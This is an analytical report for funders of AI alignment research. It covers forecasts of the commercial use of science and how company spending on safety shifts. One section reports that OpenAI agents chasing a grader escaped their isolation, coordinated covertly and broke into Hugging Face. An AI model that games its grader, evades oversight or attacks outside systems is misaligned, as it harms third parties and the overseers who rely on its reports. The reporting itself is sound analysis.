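Masclans and colleagues built a separate model for each year from 2000 to 2020, using only patent records and papers from before that year. For each model they drew 20,000 papers, half of them cited by a renewed patent, and set aside 2,500 for testing. They trained the 2020 model on papers published between 2006 and 2015, because patents first come up for renewal four years after they are granted.

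They measured accuracy by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The 21 models averaged 0.82. Masclans and colleagues cite models of invention success that scored 0.71 to 0.76 and models of startup success that scored 0.60 to 0.65. Those tasks were probably harder, because someone had already judged each invention worth reporting or each startup worth founding, whereas the abstracts ranged from cancer drugs to the gas in elliptical galaxies.

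A high AUROC doesn't mean that most of the papers a model picks will succeed. In its test, the 2020 model caught 78.6% of the cited papers and wrongly flagged 29.2% of the others. Half the test papers were successes, so 75% of the flagged papers were correct. But renewed patents cite only about 5% of papers in the wider literature. With the same error rates, the share of flagged papers that were correct would be

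(0.786 × 0.049) / (0.786 × 0.049 + 0.292 × 0.951) ≈ 12%

A larger test had similar results. Masclans and colleagues scored 5.2 million papers from 126 American universities, each with a model trained only on earlier data. Renewed patents cited 15.56% of the papers in the top quarter of scores and 0.72% of those in the bottom quarter, a 21-fold difference. Yet most papers in the top quarter had no such citation, and nearly half of all papers with one were outside the top quarter. Renewed patents may still cite some of the recent papers, because a patent granted in 2021 didn't come up for renewal until 2025.

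Even this test may overstate how well the method would work on new research. All the models start from SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text from up to about 2018. When it processes a 2010 abstract about mRNA, it may already associate the subject with later medical breakthroughs. Masclans and colleagues raise this problem and reply that accuracy hardly changed in the models for years after SciBERT's training. That is weak reassurance, because even the 2020 model was tested only on papers published by 2015, and SciBERT's training text could have included some of their later history.

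The researchers dealt better with the worry that authors could raise their scores by making their abstracts sound more commercial. They had ChatGPT rewrite 50,000 abstracts this way and found no significant change in the average score.

### What such a ranking is worth to a funder

If six areas out of ten succeed, there are 24 ways to pair a success with a failure. An AUROC of 0.82 means ranking the success above the failure in about 20 of those pairs. That would be an impressive forecast, but a funder deciding whether to leave an area to companies also needs the probability that the area will succeed, which depends heavily on the base rate.

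In the university test, 53% of the papers that renewed patents cited had top-quarter scores, against 23% of the rest. Only 2.4% of the cited papers had bottom-quarter scores, against 27% of the rest. The table applies those proportions to two base rates: the 7.4% of university papers that renewed patents cited, and the six in ten alignment areas where companies came to fund sustained research. The last column uses the invented $3 million grant from the start of this report and assumes that companies are four years behind. It also treats use by a company as though the company had paid for the research.

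| Base rate | Score | Chance of success | Value added by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | Top quarter | 16% | $9.1 million |
| 7.4% | Bottom quarter | 0.7% | $10.0 million |
| 60% | Top quarter | 78% | $5.3 million |
| 60% | Bottom quarter | 12% | $9.3 million |

When commercial use is rare, a forecast of it hardly affects the decision about which research to fund. The top-ranked papers are 21 times as likely to be used commercially as the bottom-ranked ones, but companies will probably ignore both, so funding either is almost equally worthwhile.

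When success is common, a low score is more informative than a high one. It cuts the chance of success from 60% to 12%, while a high score only raises it to 78%. These figures optimistically assume that somebody could rank ten alignment areas as accurately as these models ranked papers from all of science.

*Can AI Predict the Commercial Value of the Next Scientific Breakthrough?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, suggests that government agencies could use the scores to assess the economic impact of their grants. A charity trying not to duplicate company research would instead look for low scores among projects it already thought valuable.

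### Licensing records

A patent citation doesn't show that anything was sold, so Masclans and colleagues also checked their scores against the records of one major university's technology transfer office, which patents and licenses its scientists' inventions. They matched papers to inventions by author, date and title. Of the papers in the top quarter of scores, 25% were linked to an invention that scientists had reported, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Papers with higher scores were also more likely to lead to a licence and to revenue. Revenue is a narrow measure of success, however, because universities capture on average only 16% of the value they help create, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication.

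Among inventions in which the office had already invested, the score no longer predicted which would be licensed, lead to a startup or earn revenue. Masclans and colleagues take this as a sign that the office's staff were already acting on much of the same information. A charity's shortlist is more like that set of screened inventions than like science as a whole, because the people who draw it up have usually rejected the obvious failures. A model that is good at spotting obvious failures therefore adds less.

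### Reputation and twin discoveries

Companies may also overlook useful work because of where it comes from. After adjusting for other differences among papers in the top quarter of scores, renewed patents cited 14.7% of those from universities with the strongest commercial records and 12.3% of those from other universities. The gap was wider between researchers with strong commercial records (17.2%) and the rest (10.1%). Once Masclans and colleagues accounted for the researchers, the university made no clear difference.

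They suggest that companies search where they have found useful research before. Prominent researchers may also do better work in ways that an abstract doesn't reveal. If companies really are overlooking people, an alignment area whose researchers are obscure could wait years for private money that a better-connected area would get sooner.

Marx and Hsu (2022), in *Revisiting the Entrepreneurial Commercialization of Academic Science*, held the quality of the discovery constant by studying "twin" discoveries, where separate teams made the same discovery at about the same time. Later researchers cite the teams' papers side by side. They identified 23,851 papers reporting such discoveries. If twin papers had different outcomes, the discovery itself is unlikely to be the reason.

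They then looked for startups that involved a paper's own authors, counting either a patent held by the startup or a government small-business research grant. They found 228 cases among the twins, or about 1%, and 11,340 across 42 million papers, or roughly one in 3,700. Commercial use by this definition is so rare that a forecaster who always said "no" would almost always be right, but would miss every paper that was commercialized.

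In an ordinary comparison of papers, authors with more venture capital nearby were more likely to commercialise their work. Between twin papers, that advantage disappeared. Investors may cluster around universities that produce promising research. But a startup was still about four percentage points more likely, against a base rate of 1%, if one of the authors had previously worked with a scientist who had repeatedly commercialised research through startups. Teams that spanned several disciplines also did somewhat better. The collaborators may not be the cause, since a scientist who already wants to start a company might seek out people who have done it.

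This limits what anyone can predict from an abstract. Two papers that report the same discovery should get similar scores, even if only one team starts a company. The result also fits the history of model organisms and interpretability, where company research depended heavily on particular people. The uncertainty matters less to a funder interested in a whole area, who may not mind which team commercialises it.

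### From papers to whole areas

Base rates rise quickly with the size of the thing that somebody is trying to predict. SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows innovation policy, summarises a study of 365,380 grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Only 8.4% of the grants led directly to a patent, but 30.8% produced research that company patents cited. An area contains many grants and papers. If each of 50 papers had an independent 7.4% chance of a citation in a renewed patent, the chance of at least one would be

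1 − (1 − 0.074)^50 ≈ 98%

Predicting that companies will use something from an area means little, because even if every paper had only the bottom quarter's 0.72% chance, there would be a 30% chance of at least one citation. This calculation assumes that papers are independent, which isn't really true within an area. A useful forecast has to predict something more substantial, such as sustained company funding.

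Some evidence suggests that averages are easier to predict than individual papers. In *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?*, Tao, Thelwall and colleagues (2026) compared three language models' scores for 107,615 papers related to biotechnology with the number of patents that had cited each paper. The best model, GPT-5-mini, ranked fields well, with a correlation of 0.895 between its average scores and average patent citations (1 would be a perfect match). Within pharmacology, one of its better fields, the correlation for individual papers was only 0.49.

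This result may not help a funder compare alignment areas, because the fields tested ranged from immunology to the arts and humanities, and immunology obviously attracts more patents. Preference learning and interpretability are much more alike, and often share the same researchers and employers. The test was also retrospective. Tao and colleagues ran the models in 2026 on papers published no later than 2015, so the models' training data may have already shown which papers became important.

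A grant's stated purpose can be almost no help to a funder in predicting whether companies will use the results, even when that purpose sounds close to a product. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) reports that about 35% of "disease-oriented" NIH grants led to patents, compared with 30% of the others.

Grants can also bring about the commercial use that a funder is trying to predict. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied this using quirks in the NIH's rules for reviewing applications that gave some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their commercial prospects. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 more patents by companies. According to NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting*, the funding did not crowd out private investment in other research areas.

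This study is better evidence than ITIF's general argument that public research money attracts company money, because it separates the effect of the funding from how promising the area already was. It covers medicine, where patents are unusually important, so the effect may be larger or smaller in AI. If public funding also attracts company research in AI, a funder who correctly predicts company interest and withdraws her grants may get less company research than she predicted.

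### Why AI may be harder

The models of Masclans and colleagues did worse in computing than in most other fields, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with more than 0.85 in biology, health and the physical sciences. The researchers suggest that this is because computing changes quickly and companies patent less of their software. A company can use a training method from a published paper in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but the paper will still count as a commercial failure in the study's data unless a renewed patent cites it.

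In *Translation Readiness Index*, McCarthy, Amarasiri and Gong (2026) score an abstract by how closely it resembles those of papers whose authors patented the same invention. They similarly warn that this score can undervalue fields where research has its effect through open-source software or public policy. Alignment research often works through both.

Their results also suggest that much of what these models detect is vocabulary. The index distinguished patented work from other papers in the same journals with an AUROC of 0.774, and a much simpler method based on word frequencies did just as well. Words such as "prototype" and "device" were more common in the patented work, and "investigated" and "mortality" in the rest. In the computing papers that Masclans and colleagues scored, "malware" and "malicious" were the words most typical of high scores, while "theory" was more typical of low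 ones. A model like this might therefore rate a paper on attacking chatbots above a theorem about agents, but a funder could make that judgment without a model.

The scores also favour research that companies can use soon. Among papers that a renewed patent eventually cited, the first such citation came after 3.5 years on average, and Masclans and colleagues say their measure isn't aimed at early work that may take decades to reach the market. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (Ke, 2018) found that some papers became popular with patent-holders only after years of neglect. Much alignment research is about systems that don't exist yet, so work with a low score could easily still find commercial use later.

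The wait for patent renewals causes a further problem in a field that moves as quickly as AI. A model built the same way in 2026 could train only on papers published by 2021. Those papers predate ChatGPT, so they would contain very little information about the demand it created.

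## Whether private return belongs to a field or to a moment

The conditions under which companies use science change so quickly that Masclans and colleagues trained a new prediction model for every year. A funder of alignment research has the same problem. She may correctly judge that companies are paying for an area, move her money elsewhere, and find two years later that the companies have stopped. How much she should worry depends on where private return comes from.

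### Three positions

On one view, private return is a lasting property of a field. Companies would pay for preference learning as long as they sell AI to people who have preferences. Christiano leaned toward this view when he said that somebody else would have developed RLHF, whereas Habryka stressed how few people were working on it. If return is lasting, companies should rarely abandon a field whose research still works, and a funder can decide once whether to fund it.

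Return might instead depend on the moment, meaning the products companies are selling, the rules they face and public mood. In that case a field could lose money even if its research is as good as ever, and unrelated fields should gain and lose money at the same time. Rules can end quickly, as President Biden's reporting order did in January 2025.

The remaining possibility is that return belongs to a particular technique at a particular stage. If so, companies would pay for some techniques in a field and ignore others, and would drop a technique when a cheaper one does the same job. Interpretability looked like this in 2025, when Google DeepMind lost interest in sparse autoencoders but not in probes.

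### RLHF and debate

The contrast between RLHF and debate is good evidence that the technique matters, because the two had much else in common. Christiano and Amodei worked on both at OpenAI, and both methods aim to extend human judgement.

Debate is meant to let a human judge who couldn't have found the answer alone tell which of two arguing AI systems is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei tried this in 2018 with images of handwritten digits and a simple program as the judge, which saw only six pixels of each image. The program named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters took turns choosing them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one.

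A company with a chatbot in 2022 had little use for debate, because its raters could usually read two replies and choose the better one without hearing an argument about them. The leading developers all adopted RLHF within about a year of the InstructGPT paper, while debate stayed mostly in research.

But debate's prospects have changed along with the products. By 2024 ChatGPT was writing code that raters struggled to check, so OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in other models' code. Raters with its help did better than raters without it 60% of the time, and OpenAI said it was starting to build such critics into its rating process. Since a critic is roughly half of a debate, the return on debate depended on the moment too, because OpenAI wanted a critic once its model's work had become too hard for people to judge unaided.

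### The cuts to AI ethics teams

Fairness research dealt with failures that customers could see, the kind that ought to attract money. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Companies built teams to deal with such problems. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, and Google said in 2021 that it would double its AI ethics research staff to 200.

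Then several companies cut back within months of each other. Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team that November, just after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft reduced its ethics and society team to seven people in October and closed it in March 2023, according to the newsletter Platformer.

This is hard to explain if return is a lasting property of a field, because models were still biased and nobody had found a cheap way to fix them. Conditions at the time explain it much better, since technology companies were laying off staff and hurrying to release chatbots. In a recording obtained by Platformer, a Microsoft executive told the ethics team that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly.

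Cost-cutting can't be the whole explanation, though. Twitter's cuts may reflect little more than the tastes of a new owner. Microsoft was putting billions of dollars into OpenAI in early 2023 and had a team attacking the new chatbots. It still wanted people who could find faults in a product about to ship, even though it had lost interest in people who advised designers on possible harms. It also kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and in 2024 it counted more than 400 people working on responsible AI across the company. The closure of a well-known team can therefore make it seem that more work has stopped than really has.

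### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever were to lead it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

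Even a company that kept this promise could have let the work shrink to almost nothing as a share of its research. The 20% referred to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power had tripled every year, the same amount would have been

20% / 3³ ≈ 0.7%

of the total by July 2026. A funder who read the announcement as a lasting commitment to spend a fifth of OpenAI's resources on alignment would have misread it.

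Leike blamed the company's priorities. Inkeybit's *OpenAI safety philosophy guide* quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman's explanation for safety researchers' departures was more personal. He told the New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

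Neither explanation implies that the research had stopped being useful. Leike continued it at Anthropic, and OpenAI was recruiting for a new misalignment team the following year. The problem the team worked on was no less serious in 2024 than in 2023, but OpenAI's enthusiasm for it rose, fell and rose again in about three years. OpenAI never published what it spent, so its announcements may have varied more than its budget.

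### From human raters to automatic graders

The market for human feedback shows a different pattern. Surge AI and Scale AI were the leading suppliers in 2024. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. Google and OpenAI, which compete with Meta, reportedly moved their work elsewhere, and Scale laid off 14% of its staff a month later. Scale's customers still valued human feedback but didn't want to buy it from a company partly owned by a rival.

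A larger change in what developers bought was already under way. In December 2022, Anthropic had shown that an AI model could do some of the judging by comparing answers against written principles. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had learned to reason largely by attempting mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check.

A system trained for too long with RLHF learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. An automatic check that compares a mathematical answer with the correct one doesn't make such mistakes, so developers can train for much longer. But somebody has to write the problems and the checks. For office work this can mean building an environment, such as a simulated accounts department with its own spreadsheets and a program that scores the result. An accountant who helps build one gets paid once, and the model can attempt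 the task thousands of times.

Developers moved their spending accordingly. In September 2025 xAI dismissed about 500 general-purpose raters and said it would hire ten times as many specialist tutors. The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Mercor, which supplies experts, took in more money in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

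The field therefore still attracts commercial funding, although one of its techniques is used less than before. A forecast that companies would keep paying for human judgement has held up well, and much better than a forecast that they would keep paying large crowds to choose the better of two replies, although some of that work continues.

This change also made another kind of alignment research more valuable, because automatic checks can have holes, and heavy training pressure on a model will push the model toward exploiting them.

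### What happened in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face began with agents that were trying to satisfy an automatic grader. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which turned out to be impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and 93% of the exercises they later discussed with each other were among those 198.

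OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but they found that they could leave messages in a shared system for installing software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

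The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data, but they believed that the grader would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so breaking into another company did not raise their scores.

Wijk and colleagues had access to over a thousand transcripts but had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

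### An argument from equilibrium

If return depends on the moment, an event like the break-in should change it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, makes that argument. A company pays for safety work until the next dollar would earn more if spent on making models more capable. The break-in made harm from AI agents look more likely and more expensive, so companies should now pay for more safety work before reaching that point.

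A simple model, which is not in the post, shows what this would do to a charitable grant. Suppose that the next dollar of safety work earns a company *A* / *S*, where *S* is the total that anyone has spent on that work, and that a dollar spent on capabilities earns *r*. The company then adds money until

*S* = *A* / *r*

Suppose *A* is $20 million and *r* is 2. The company wants a total of $10 million. If a charity has already given $12 million, the company adds nothing, and the grant has raised the total by $2 million. Now suppose a scandal triples *A* to $60 million. The company wants $30 million, so it adds $18 million to the charity's $12 million. Without the grant it would have spent $30 million itself, so the grant has added nothing to the total.

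The return on capabilities can rise too, and if *r* also tripled, the company would again want only $10 million. This is a real possibility. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes OpenAI and Anthropic racing each other towards stock-market listings that could value them in the trillions of dollars, while admitting they might lose control of their systems.

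The model also depends on a company being able to use the charity's work in place of its own. The post accepts that this is much less true of work that helps prevent extinction but does little to protect a company's business. It adds that charities have so far wasted little money on work companies would have done anyway, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to do work that mattered for extinction. Azoulay and colleagues' findings on NIH grants for medical research suggest that outside money can even attract company research.

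The post later compares safety effort to a thermostat. Alarming events make companies, governments and the public more worried, which leads to more safety effort and so to fewer alarming events. Then people relax and the effort falls. On this account, the money that came in after July 2026 will probably disappear if it prevents another incident.

Private return may outlast the moment that creates it. *Why AI Safety should be for profit* points to cybersecurity, where costly breaches gave rise to a large industry. That industry has lasted, partly because criminals keep attacking, which reminds customers why they pay. As AI agents become more capable, they may provide similar reminders by misbehaving, even if nobody is trying to make them do so.

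An alarming event prompts more effort only if somebody recognises it and can get the company to act. One of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using the message system in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was.

The post's more troubling conclusion is that safety work which prevents visible incidents might be slightly harmful, because a large but survivable disaster could persuade governments to agree on a treaty. It recommends political advocacy and research on treaty verification instead. But it concedes in a footnote that neglecting safety work could lead to small early incidents, which would prompt companies to prevent larger ones. A funder who followed this reasoning would be risking the security of companies like Hugging Face on a guess about how governments respond to disasters.

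### What OpenAI spent afterwards

There is good evidence that OpenAI changed its spending. After the break-in, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. If that computing cost a hypothetical $500 million a year, monitoring would add about $100 million. For comparison, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million.

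In August OpenAI also moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to improving security, according to a Reuters source cited in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. In November it more than quadrupled its rewards for reporting critical weaknesses, and it brought in researchers from the security firm Cathedral to test its defences. By then it was monitoring most uses of its models inside and outside the company, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports.

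Most of this money is for security and monitoring, and evidence of a larger budget for alignment research is much harder to find. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act, but the company gave no figure. Its largest pledge, $1 billion for organisations such as water companies and community banks, is for cybersecurity rather than alignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) explains that the pledge consists of credit for OpenAI's own cybersecurity products.

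Some evidence points the other way. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. This happened at the end of July, within two weeks of when the company admitted that its agents were responsible for the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* offers the kinder reading that specialists in biological and cyber risks may achieve more alongside the engineers who build the models. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026), OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October for a "breach of trust" after they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety.

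It is also unclear how much of the new spending the break-in caused. OpenAI had found early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, which would have been a reason to tighten security anyway. On August 18 the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening them in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's abilities.

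The evidence about other companies is thinner. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«غوغل» تطلق «Gemini 4 Argon» عالمياً للمهام المعقدة* reports that Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, cut off direct internet access for all its internal model evaluations. The article also criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for publishing too little to show whether they spend enough on safety.

OpenAI's response favours the view that return belongs to particular techniques. The company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it hadn't run them on the tests that went wrong. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Applying ChatGPT's standard instructions and software to the same exercises could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI first paused research runs in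 which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet. Over the following weeks, it extended its monitoring and its existing alignment techniques to more of its training and testing.

Research that makes monitoring cheaper now has an obvious private return. If monitoring cost $100 million a year, a method that halved the cost would save $50 million. The first stage of OpenAI's new system is a set of detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, much like the probes Google DeepMind uses. A charity has little reason to pay for faster detectors, but more reason to pay for research on whether a model could learn to evade them.

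The break-in may also have started to change the prospects of multi-agent safety, which companies had mostly ignored. OpenAI says it is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. This work addresses one specific failure, and it's too early to tell whether broader research will follow.

One type of expertise became more valuable without bringing in revenue. METR, which employs Wijk and Cotra, followed its usual policy and took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. A funder who looked only at customer payments would see no demand for METR's work.

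The change was sudden. *AI Safety has 12 months left*, a LessWrong post written before the break-in, said that safety had "lost the market" because its supporters had bet that users, regulators and investors would care about it. A funder who took either post as a description of the field's permanent condition would have made the same mistake.

### Companies' long retreat from science

Corporate interest in research can also change over decades. In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi studied large American companies from 1980 to 2006. They found that company scientists in a range of industries published less over time, and that the stock market came to value companies' scientific research less but their patents about the same.

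Arora and colleagues connect the decline with globalisation and with companies concentrating on fewer lines of business. They found little evidence that science had become less useful to industry or that companies had merely become more secretive. Nelson had argued in 1959 that a company that makes many things has a good chance of using an unexpected discovery somewhere, which implies that a more specialised company should do less basic research.

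Companies had therefore become less willing to produce scientific knowledge, though they still wanted to use it. A funder who sees companies using the results of an alignment area shouldn't assume that those companies will keep paying for the research.

In AI, by contrast, research has so far moved toward companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research moving out of universities and into AI companies and better-resourced nonprofits. Part of the reason may be that a general-purpose model serves lawyers, programmers and biologists, so a discovery about how to control it can improve the product for all of them. If developers specialize, or if competition drives down their profits, they could retreat from research as older industries did.

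These trends also show that "the moment" can be long. The American telephone monopoly supported basic research at Bell Labs for decades, until the government broke up the company in 1984. Someone making three-year grants in 1960 could safely have treated that support as permanent. OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, didn't last as long as a typical grant.

### Reviewing, staging and returning

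If there is a 20% chance each year that a company will stop paying for an area, the chance that it keeps paying for the next three years is 0.8³, or about 51%. A funder who leaves an area to companies should therefore set a date to review it, sooner for work that depends on a few enthusiasts or a recent scandal than for work that improves a product every day.

At a review she should look at what a company has done, because announcements are a poor guide. In early 2024, asking how much computing power the Superalignment team was getting would have been more useful than rereading OpenAI's promise. For monitoring, she could ask in 2027 whether OpenAI is still spending 20%, or whether it has begun to exempt the less worrying tests.

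Staged grants deal with the opposite risk, that a company takes over work the charity is still funding. Suppose a grant pays $1 million at the start of each of three years, and each year there is a 30% chance that a company takes over the work for good. If the funder checks before each payment and stops when a company has arrived, she expects to pay

1 + 0.7 + 0.7² = $2.19 million

instead of $3 million. If each review costs $100,000 in staff time and disruption, she will spend about $170,000 on reviews to save $810,000. But if the yearly chance is only 5%, she will spend about $195,000 on reviews to save less than $150,000. Staging suits an area like monitoring in late 2026. For agent foundations, where no company is likely to turn up, a plain three-year grant is cheaper and lets researchers plan.

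Staging also gives researchers a reason to avoid companies, or to play down the commercial uses of their work, if they know their grant will end when a company takes an interest. The funder can reduce this problem by promising several months' notice and letting the group propose a related project that companies are still ignoring.

Funders can return to an area most easily soon after a company leaves it, while the company's former staff are looking for work. Google forced out Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its ethical AI team, in December 2020, though it said she had resigned. A year later she opened an independent research institute with $3.7 million from foundations including MacArthur and Ford. The foundations could act quickly because a well-known researcher already had a plan. A funder who wants to act as quickly in alignment could stay in touch with researchers in company teams and keep some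 money uncommitted, since a team's closure rarely coincides with a grant deadline.
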